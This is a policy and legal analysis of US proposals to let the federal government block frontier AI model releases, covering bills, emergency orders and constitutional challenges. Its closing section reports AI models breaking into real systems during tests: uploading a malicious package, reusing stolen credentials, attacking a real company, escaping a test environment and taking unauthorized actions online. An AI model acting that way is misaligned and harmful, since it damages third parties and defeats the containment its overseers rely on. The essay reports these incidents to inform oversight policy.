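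A department may also have goals that conflict with using its power. Axios reported in November that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not carried out a crackdown on companies suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China, although President Trump had approved it three times in 2026. According to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), which summarizes the report, Lutnick warned that new controls would "start a trade war with China". A secretary who worried about American AI exports might be equally reluctant to stop an American model.

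A new agency would avoid that conflict but could not start at once. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it. An independent commission, with members from both parties serving staggered terms, would take at least as long to set up. It would also need protection from the White House, and how much Congress could provide depends on how far the Constitution lets it limit the president's power to fire commissioners.

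Favoritism is one of the main fears about a release gate, so the argument for a commission is stronger here than in many other fields. Congress could leave testing to the Commerce Department center that already does it and have a commission decide on releases. One official could hold the emergency power, since a commission might need days to meet and vote.

### What the developer submits

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could ask for a model's weights, code and training data. The bill contains no specific rules for protecting them from spies.

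The July FRONTIER Act would leave most of this material with the company. The largest developers would have to give their verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to reasonable security rules. The verifier would report to the government at least every six months. Keeping the material at the company would reduce the risk of a leak, but officials would depend on the judgment of a firm the developer chose and paid. To limit that problem, the bill would let the under secretary order extra assessments and revoke a verifier's license.

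Every large developer would also have to register and pay a fee before developing or deploying a frontier model. The July text gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete filing, although registration resembles a license. The form covers the company's owners and contacts but not the model's safety.

### The standard for a decision

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no standard for release because it gives nobody the job of deciding whether a model can be released. It lists harms that testers should look for, including loss of control, use by terrorists and a "significant erosion" of labor markets. That list is fine for a research program but would be too broad as a licensing standard, because an official could block almost any useful model on the ground that it might replace workers.

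The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk more narrowly. A model must be able to contribute materially to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as help with a weapon that is not publicly available or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Casualty and damage thresholds of this size are common in American bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whereas European Union law covers a wider set of harms.

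Verifiers would then judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, based on the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model would bring its users $5 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of contributing to a $1 billion attack. The model would pass because the expected loss would be only $10 million. Almost any popular model could pass such a test unless the verifier gave extra weight to deaths or very large disasters. Congress could instead set limits on particular abilities, such as how much a model may help an untrained person make a biological weapon.

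### The deadline and what silence means

None of these bills sets a deadline for approving a model, since none requires approval. But the Hawley–Blumenthal bill makes deployment unlawful while a developer has failed to provide requested material, and it does not limit the number of requests, so an official could delay a launch indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more. A firm deadline for the government to make its requests would prevent this.

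The statute would also need a rule for missed agency deadlines, and the best rule may depend on how the company plans to release the model. A missed deadline could count as approval for a model that will run only on the company's servers, since the company can still withdraw it, and as refusal for an open-weight model. Congress could also allow the agency one extension if it explained in writing what it still needed to test.

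### Emergency orders

The July FRONTIER Act comes closest to letting an official block a release. Section 8 would allow the commerce secretary to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has four steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, usually after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
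2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must rule within 30 days of the request.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order, with written findings, that lasts 90 days.
4. The secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but needs a new finding based on current facts.

Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, calls this emergency authority unique. Because it covers development, the secretary could use it before a model's first release. But a company that had received no order could still launch a model without seeking approval.

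Much would depend on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Because those words describe the risk rather than the disaster, a secretary could argue that a dangerous model poses a present risk as soon as it exists, even if an attack is months away. A court might read them more narrowly because Congress put them in a section on emergencies.

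Section 8 would also limit the government by being the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be unenforceable if it was based mainly on such a risk, and the developer could sue. Officials could try to avoid the rule by citing another reason, such as foreign military use.

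The SAFE AI Act would include a similar power. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The outline comes from two Democrats, Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the bill's text.

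### Penalties, secrecy and appeals

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. The July FRONTIER Act caps fines at $1 million a day for breaking the reporting rules and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it might treat a $1 million daily fine as a business expense. Executives would probably worry more about the FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to 10 years in prison for willfully violating an emergency order.

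Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed safety report could teach criminals how to misuse a model. The FRONTIER Act exempts verifiers' reports from public-records requests but requires companies to publish redacted copies. The secretary would have to publish redacted versions of final emergency orders, but not of provisional ones. So the public might not learn for weeks that the government had stopped a model, although Congress would receive the order within three days.

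A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Before a final order, the developer could bring only constitutional claims, so a provisional order could keep a model off the market for 45 days without ordinary court review. A developer could lose its lead over a rival in that time. It would still have better protection than Anthropic had in June, because the secretary would have to hold a hearing on request, share the evidence and justify the order.

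### Staff and money

An agency with a firm deadline needs enough testers to meet it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new money, so the Energy Department would have to take staff and computers from other work. The Great American AI Act would authorize funding for the Commerce Department's testing center, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

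The FRONTIER Act would shift much of the cost to developers, who would pay their own auditors and verifiers. Its government fees would cover only the cost of running the registry. The bill depends on an industry of licensed verifiers that does not yet exist. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would not have to comply until a year after the first suitable verifier got its license. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the verification requirement probably could not take effect before late August 2028.

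### Heron under two of the bills

Suppose a very large developer owns Heron, the invented model that finds software flaws, and plans to give it to several banks on March 1, 2029. Assume Congress has passed the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and it is fully in force. On February 1 the Energy Department requests Heron's weights, code and training data, and the company supplies them two weeks later. On February 20 testers report that Heron broke into a well-defended practice network and recommend keeping it contained. The company ignores the advice and lawfully gives Heron to the banks on March 1.

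If the company had released Heron but not handed over the weights until March 31, it would have been in violation for at least 30 days, and the fine would have been at least $30 million.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the same test result could lead to an order before the release.

| Date in 2029 | What happens |
|---|---|
| February 20 | The company's verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk and has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. |
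| February 26 | After giving the company a chance to fix the problem, the secretary issues a provisional order against the release. |
| March 1 | The banks do not receive Heron. |
| March 8 | The company requests a hearing on the last day allowed. |
| April 7 | The secretary must rule on the company's objections by this date. |
| April 10 | The secretary issues a final order, two days before the provisional one would expire. |
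| July 9 | The final order expires unless the secretary renews it. |

If the company released Heron on March 1 despite the order and withdrew it 30 days later, it could owe up to $300 million, and anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison. If the verifier had instead found a serious danger that was not imminent, the company could have launched on schedule after sending the government a report.

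### What developers want, and the case against licensing

OpenAI and Anthropic both want federal rules, but they differ on whether the government should be able to block a model's release. OpenAI published its position in June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It wants Congress to turn the main state laws into national rules and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI also wants a stronger federal testing center, but its plan would make evaluation mandatory without letting the center block a model.

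Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process. It has a practical reason to want one, since the June order gave no standard that the company could meet to get its models back. A November statement quoted by Hashim and colleagues, however, accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and David Sacks has argued that its plan would burden smaller competitors. A high spending threshold would answer part of this objection, because a company that spends $1 billion on AI is not a small business. The objection would be stronger if Congress based the threshold only on computing power, because computing power tends to get cheaper and more companies would cross the same threshold each year.

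The White House has warned that regulation could slow innovation and help China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025). Licensing could also make officials too cautious. The public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster, but few people would notice the benefits lost when they delayed a safe one. A firm deadline would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a nervous official could still refuse a model on the last day.

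Opponents can also argue that the government should not license models when it cannot yet measure their abilities well. If tests missed a dangerous ability, federal approval could give customers false confidence, and tests that exaggerated the danger would keep a useful model off the market. This is a good reason to build up testing first, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would do, but a weaker argument against an emergency power for cases where the evidence is already clear.

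### State law

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois already have laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting for frontier models. In November New York began registering developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must sign up by January 1 and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to AI Policy Daily. That month a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed letting the state cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would start working on the proposals with legislators in January. The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law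 firm Pillsbury (2026). Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and their July bill would have permanently barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as safety audits and incident reporting.

### The next Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. All pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* expired the same way after senators introduced it on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before the previous Congress ended.

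The new majority will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings. That could help Trahan and Beyer, who had already led a bipartisan appeal for faster action in September, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, another Democratic supporter of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing models. His proposal followed an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

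State law will probably be the hardest issue to settle. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws before he persuaded Trahan. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the July bill would override state laws immediately, while the private verifiers meant to oversee companies would take years to set up. Trahan's November update appears to meet much of this objection, because a federal minimum normally lets states go further. But the update also gives Republicans, and a president who wants a single national rule, less reason to support the bill.

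Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and then the president's signature. Trump has opposed a "blocker" on AI releases and signed an order that ruled out using its review as a license, so he would probably veto a general requirement for approval before release unless a serious incident changed his mind. An emergency power has a better chance because members of both parties have already backed one.

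Congress can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, which contained AI provisions, including one that created the National AI Advisory Committee. He objected partly because the bill did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, and the bill became law.

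## Constitutional objections to a release gate

A company barred from releasing a finished model would have good reason to sue and could raise several objections at once. How well those objections fare would depend heavily on whether Congress passed a law requiring approval before release or the president ordered an agency to license models, citing an older law as authority.

| Objection | Gate made by statute | Gate made by executive action |
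|---|---|---|
| It restrains speech in advance | Strong for research papers, uncertain for open weights, weak for online access | Stronger, because an order cannot supply all the safeguards that courts expect |
| Congress never clearly authorized it | Almost certain to fail | Likely to succeed |
| Congress gave away too much power | Unlikely to succeed | Mainly a reason to read the old law narrowly |
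| Its commissioners are shielded from dismissal | Likely to succeed, but the gate would survive | Irrelevant if the president controls the officials |
| The wrong official made the decision | Easy to prevent in drafting | Depends on who signs |
| The company had no fair hearing | Could win a better hearing | Could win a better hearing, with better odds |

### The free-speech argument

The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Opponents of a release gate would argue that a model, or the text it produces, is speech, and that a gate bans this speech until an official allows it. Courts call such a ban a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional.

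The constitutional presumption against blocking speech before publication is well established. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurrence that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It is harder to say whether a model counts as speech and whether a licensing system should be treated like a ban.

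Much of the argument about models relies on three cases about computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle, but the government required a license to export it. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). It reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the Export Administration Regulations let officials refuse a license on vague grounds without review by a court. The Commerce Department used the same regulations against Anthropic in 2026.

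*Bernstein* is not binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place. The panel had also limited its ruling to source code and did not decide the status of object code.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In his case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what a program can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

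The appeals court in New York decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) on that qualification. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the copyright law behind the order targeted the program's function. Judges apply a fairly lenient test, called intermediate scrutiny, to "content-neutral" rules, which do not depend on what the speech says. Such a rule must serve an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

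*Software is Speech* (2026), by the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, rejects this approach and argues that weaker protection for functional code "has no grounding in Supreme Court precedent". The Supreme Court has never decided how far code is speech. But in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's concern about Chinese access to Americans' data. Government lawyers defending a release gate for AI would probably cite that case first.

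### When a license to speak is lawful

The Supreme Court has allowed some systems of advance permission, but in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) it unanimously overturned the conviction of a Baltimore theater manager who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have approved the film. The Court ruled against the system because an exhibitor whose film was rejected had to file a lawsuit, with no assurance of a quick ruling.

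The Court required three safeguards. The censor had to carry the burden of proving that the film was unprotected. The censor had to grant a license or go to court within a short, fixed period. The court then had to decide promptly.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these safeguards to an AI license and add a requirement for clear standards from other cases. They conclude that a licensing law would probably survive even if the First Amendment covers models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the publisher's page for a retitled version of the study, calls it "a starting point for future work". The outcome in court is less certain than their conclusion suggests.

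The *Freedman* safeguards conflict with some features that would make a gate effective. An AI law might follow drug law by making the developer prove that its model is safe and by barring it from publishing the weights if the agency misses its deadline to decide. If weights are speech, those would be among the law's most vulnerable provisions. Congress could instead require the agency to go to court before the deadline and prove that the model is dangerous.

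The procedural safeguards matter less if the gate is content-neutral. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a neutral permit rule for large events in parks did not need all of these safeguards, though it still needed clear standards. A test of whether a model can autonomously break into a computer network looks neutral in this sense, but testing whether it will write instructions for a biological weapon is closer to regulating content, because the examiner has to read what the model writes.

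A rule that restricts speech based on its content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrow restriction. Mark and Scher think a rule about biological weapons could pass. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid an American group from teaching even peaceful skills to foreign terrorist organizations, without proof that an attack was near. They are less confident about a rule aimed at the risk that humans lose control of an AI system, because some judges might find that risk too abstract.

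A gate would be much harder to defend in court if officials judged a model's opinions. Some developers write documents that set out the values they want a model to have, and Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of these documents raises a First Amendment problem. An agency that held up a model because its answers seemed too liberal or too conservative would almost certainly lose a First Amendment challenge.

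### Weights, online access and research papers

The free-speech objection is stronger for some kinds of release than others. Publishing weights looks most like what Bernstein wanted to do, since the developer gives the public a file. But nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation of anything. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to each other. Mark and Scher agree and think the First Amendment is more likely to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss than the weights.

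*CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) supports this view. The appeals court in New York upheld a registration requirement for a company that sold software telling customers when to trade currency futures. Customers were supposed to follow its signals mechanically, and the court found that such signals lacked the protection of ordinary speech.

Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have "a clear claim to treatment as a form of pure speech". Researchers do study and modify published weights, so they have some value for communication. A gate that bars publication entirely is also harder to call a small burden. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. That is sensible advice for Congress, because a fair procedure would limit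 regulators far less than losing the whole law.

When a company sells access to a model over the internet, customers receive the model's answers but not its weights, so the speech claim rests on the answers. *AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026) bases that claim on the public's right to receive information, whatever its source, and on the developer's editorial choices about training data and safeguards. The law professor Peter Salib replies that a model's answers are not the speech of any protected speaker. He would still give the answers some protection, as courts do when the government regulates a tool that people use to speak, such as a loudspeaker.

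Courts have barely begun to address whether a language model's output is speech. According to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026), the first judge to face the question said in 2025 that she was "not prepared" at that early stage to hold that it is. The case later settled.

Even if a model's answers are speech, courts would be more likely to apply intermediate scrutiny to a release gate because it would not forbid anyone to express an idea. Customers could still use older models or write the text themselves. Opponents could cite the Supreme Court's 1983 decision striking down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, which held that the government may not single out the tools of expression. But that tax served only to raise money, which a state could do in other ways. The government would have a better reason for delaying a model that had broken into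 a well-defended network. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the speech objections to a similar California safety bill "quite weak", although its contributors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

As with the June order, a customer might be more willing to sue than the developer, and customers have their own claim to receive information. In June 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball asked who outside the AI companies could bring such suits and warned that winning was "not going to be easy, given the national security implications" (quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*).

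Research papers have the strongest protection. A paper that explains a training method is speech from one person to others, and Mark and Scher say that requiring government clearance for it would be a classic prior restraint. The best precedent for the government is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. A gate should therefore define "release" as access to a model or its weights, and exclude papers.

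A gate would also require developers to give the government information, which raises the separate question of compelled speech. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. LawAI reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could win later. Requiring confidential reports to an agency should be easier to defend than requiring publication.

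A release gate created by executive action would face all these arguments with weaker safeguards. The president can set deadlines for officials, but only Congress can create a special court procedure and require judges to hear cases quickly.

### Clear authorization from Congress

The major questions doctrine is the greatest threat to a release gate imposed by the executive branch. Under this doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. Opponents would argue that licensing frontier models is such a power, and that no existing statute mentions it.

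In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered the EPA's 2015 plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants. The Clean Air Act let the EPA set limits based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency read those words to include moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court ruled 6–3 that such a large change to the energy market needed "clear congressional authorization", and that this old and rarely used provision did not provide it.

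Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a licensing system for AI would raise a major question. They note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. The facts closely resemble those of *West Virginia*, because an agency would again be using general language that Congress wrote for something else to claim a new power over a large industry.

The government could answer that licensing protects national security, where Congress often deliberately gives the president broad powers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made this point in a 2025 concurrence, writing that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The argument might save an order about foreign access to one dangerous model, but probably not a general licensing requirement for American companies selling to American customers.

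Until 2024 the government could also have relied on *Chevron* deference, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give weight to an agency's reading if it is thorough and consistent over time, but a new reading adopted for frontier models would have no record of consistency.

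Neither case would threaten a statute that plainly required approval before release, but *Loper Bright* would still limit how the agency used it. If the law covered "release" and the agency tried to license a company's internal use of a model, a judge would decide what "release" means without deferring to the agency. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly leave a judgment to an agency, so it could let the agency decide which risks are unacceptable, within limits written into the law.

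Even with a clear statute, the agency could take months to issue a rule. Under the usual process described by Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days, and review of the final rule another 90. That is up to 240 days, not counting drafting time, and the agency might have to repeat the process whenever it changed its tests. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this process. An exemption would save time, but public comments help an agency find mistakes and show a court that it considered objections, so the agency would need some other way to hear from outside experts.

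### How much power Congress can hand over

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. An opponent could argue that a law against releasing models with an "unacceptable risk" leaves the real decision to an official, because it does not say which risks count or how large they may be. Lawyers call this the nondelegation objection.

In nondelegation challenges, the Supreme Court asks only whether Congress has given the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. It has struck down statutes for lacking one in just two cases, both in 1935. In 2001 it unanimously upheld a law telling the EPA to set air standards "requisite to protect the public health". That wording is hardly more precise than "unacceptable risk" would be in a law on model releases.

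Some lawyers expected the Supreme Court to become stricter about Congress delegating power to agencies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, schools and others. Congress let the Federal Communications Commission decide how much phone companies must pay into the fund and set no maximum. The Court upheld the law 6–3. Justice Elena Kagan found that the statute gave the agency enough guidance by describing whom the fund should help and which services it should cover, and by requiring contributions to be "sufficient" for that purpose.

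A gate would probably pass this test if Congress listed the kinds of harm to be considered. The casualty and damage thresholds in the FRONTIER Act would be more than enough. A standard of "unacceptable risk" alone would be a closer case, because the Court expects Congress to give more guidance when an agency has power over a large part of the economy, and three justices dissented in *Consumers' Research*.

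The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* also bears on proposals that rely on private verifiers. A private company calculated how much money the Universal Service Fund needed, and the challengers called this an unlawful transfer of government power. The Court disagreed because the company only advised the FCC, which made the final decision. A private verifier could therefore test a model and recommend refusing its release, but Congress should leave the refusal to a government official.

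A standard can satisfy the rule on delegation and still be too vague to govern a license to speak. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Black minister who had led a civil rights march without a permit. The city's law let officials refuse permits to protect "public welfare" or "good order", and the Court held that a law requiring a license to speak must contain "narrow, objective, and definite standards". Congress should write the standard for an AI license to meet this stricter rule, in case a court decides that models are speech.

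If the executive branch created a release gate under an old statute, the nondelegation objection would mostly strengthen the argument that Congress must clearly authorize one. Judges might doubt that Congress could let the president license any technology he considered dangerous, and would therefore prefer to read the statute more narrowly.

### Whether commissioners can be independent

A commission guards better against favoritism if the president cannot fire its members at will. That protection used to depend on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy differences. The law allowed the president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit, reasoning that the FTC's work was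 partly legislative and partly judicial rather than executive.

President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without claiming either had done anything wrong. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's firing 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. The FTC does so when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them, so the president must be able to remove its members at will.

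An AI commission would do at least some of this work, because refusing a license means applying a statute to a private company. A provision protecting its members from dismissal would almost certainly be invalid, but that would be of little help to a company challenging a refusal. In earlier cases the Court struck down only the protection and left the rest of the law in force. Its opinion in *Slaughter* pointed to the same approach, so the commission could continue with members the president could fire.

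The decision left some protections in place or undecided:

- The Court did not rule on bodies whose powers are only "investigative and informative".
- It set aside the question of specialized courts such as the Tax Court.
- It did not directly address lower-ranking officers whom a department head appoints.
- The Federal Reserve remains a special case because of its history.

The Court also decided *Trump v. Cook*, a case about the Federal Reserve, the same day. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes *Cook* as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Lisa Cook argue her case before firing her. Under either account, a new AI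 regulator could hardly claim a history like the Federal Reserve's.

The exception for investigative bodies is more promising. Congress could try to create a testing board, with members protected from removal, that examined models and published its findings, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does after accidents. A separate official, whom the president could remove, would decide whether to license each model. The president could still reject the board's advice, but would have to do so in public.

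Congress can also control how a commission acts. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote for decisions. If the president's party held three of five seats and every decision needed four votes, at least one member from the other party would have to agree.

These rules may not work if the president fires members and leaves their seats empty, because a commission without a quorum could not decide anything. If the law treated a missed deadline as approval, a president who disliked the gate could let models be released without review by firing commissioners. The same firings would stop every release if the law treated a missed deadline as refusal. Congress would need a backup, such as giving the decision to a Senate-confirmed official whenever the commission lacked a quorum.

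### Who may sign the decision

Under the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, the president nominates principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. Congress can let the president alone, a department head or a court appoint inferior officers, who work under a principal officer's supervision.

In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that inferior officers could not have the final word for the executive branch. The case concerned patent office judges, appointed by the commerce secretary, who could cancel a patent without review by any superior in the executive branch. As a remedy, the Court let the office's director, whom the Senate confirms, review the judges' decisions.

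The same rule would apply to CAISSI. Its director, if appointed by the commerce secretary, could make the first decision on a model, as long as the secretary or another principal officer could reverse it. Congress could provide for that review in one sentence of a statute. The risk is greater if the executive branch improvises a gate, because a White House adviser without a proper appointment might make the real decision. A company that proved this could have a court set the decision aside, although a properly appointed official might then reach the same result.

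### Fair procedure when the evidence is secret

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty or property without "due process of law". A developer would argue that a gate keeps it from using valuable property, and that it can't defend itself if the evidence or the test is classified. The threshold under Executive Order 14409, for example, is classified, so if a gate used the same benchmark, the government could refuse a model without telling the company what the model had failed.

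The government might first reply that a developer has no right to a license it has not yet received. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk of a licensing law negligible, but they advise Congress to state what a developer is entitled to and from what point in development. That would help both sides. If the law provides that the agency "shall" approve any model that meets the standard, a developer whose model qualifies has a much stronger claim to a fair decision than if approval is discretionary.

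Courts decide how much procedure due process requires by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest. For a frontier developer, the private interest is large, and tests of new models can easily be wrong. But the government's need for secrecy can justify a more limited hearing. In *Ralls*, the wind-farm case, the government had to share only its unclassified evidence.

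*Jifry v. FAA* (2004) is closer to a licensing dispute. After the September 11 attacks, the government revoked the American pilot certificates of two Saudi men it considered security risks, without showing them the classified evidence. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the revocations, partly because the judges could examine the secret file themselves. An AI developer might get to see more evidence than the pilots did, because it is an American company with a large investment at stake, but *Jifry* suggests that it has no general right to see all of it.

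Judges are sometimes uncomfortable with evidence that only one side can see. In the 2025 TikTok case, the Supreme Court based its decision on the public record and did not use the classified material the government had filed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to welcome that choice. An agency that relied entirely on secret evidence would be taking a risk, even if the law allowed it.

Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the agency to provide an unclassified summary of its reasons and to give the company's lawyers access to classified evidence once they had security clearances. Suppose an agency refused to allow the release of Heron, the invented model that finds software flaws. If the agency disclosed only that Heron had failed a classified test, the developer would have nothing specific to respond to. Disclosing that Heron had broken into a defended network without human help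 would let the developer repeat the experiment, challenge the result or fix the problem, without revealing how the government's network was built.

An executive gate would be more vulnerable to this objection. After the unexplained June order, Anthropic could have argued that it was entitled at least to the unclassified reasons and a chance to respond. But courts usually remedy an unfair hearing by ordering a new one. Unless a judge also suspended the order, the model could stay offline until the government had repeated the process.

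## What a release gate would catch and what it would miss

If Congress passed a release gate and the courts upheld it, an official could block any frontier model before outsiders got access. But the gate would cover only releases, and only those by developers subject to American law. The official would also depend on what testers could learn in a few weeks. Such a gate would not have caught several incidents in 2026, although outside testers found at least one serious weakness in time for the developer to fix it.

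### Harm during testing

Claude models broke into real computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had searched its records after OpenAI admitted that several OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that those models reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

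In each of Anthropic's exercises, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic later concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

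A release gate would not have prevented these break-ins, because they happened during testing. One of the models was an internal research model that Anthropic never intended for general release, so a reviewer might never have seen it.

Mandatory testing could add to this risk. Testers often need a model without its safeguards, and government testers can lose control of a model too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access. A law that required testing would therefore need rules for containing the models under test.

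A reviewer would probably have missed the problem in Mythos 5. Anthropic's own audits before release did not warn it of misbehavior this severe. When the company later recreated the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But Anthropic designed that test after the incident, when it knew what to look for. A government office with 30 days and less access would have had little chance of thinking of the test before the incident.

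### Models that stay inside the company

Companies also use unreleased models to build their successors. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

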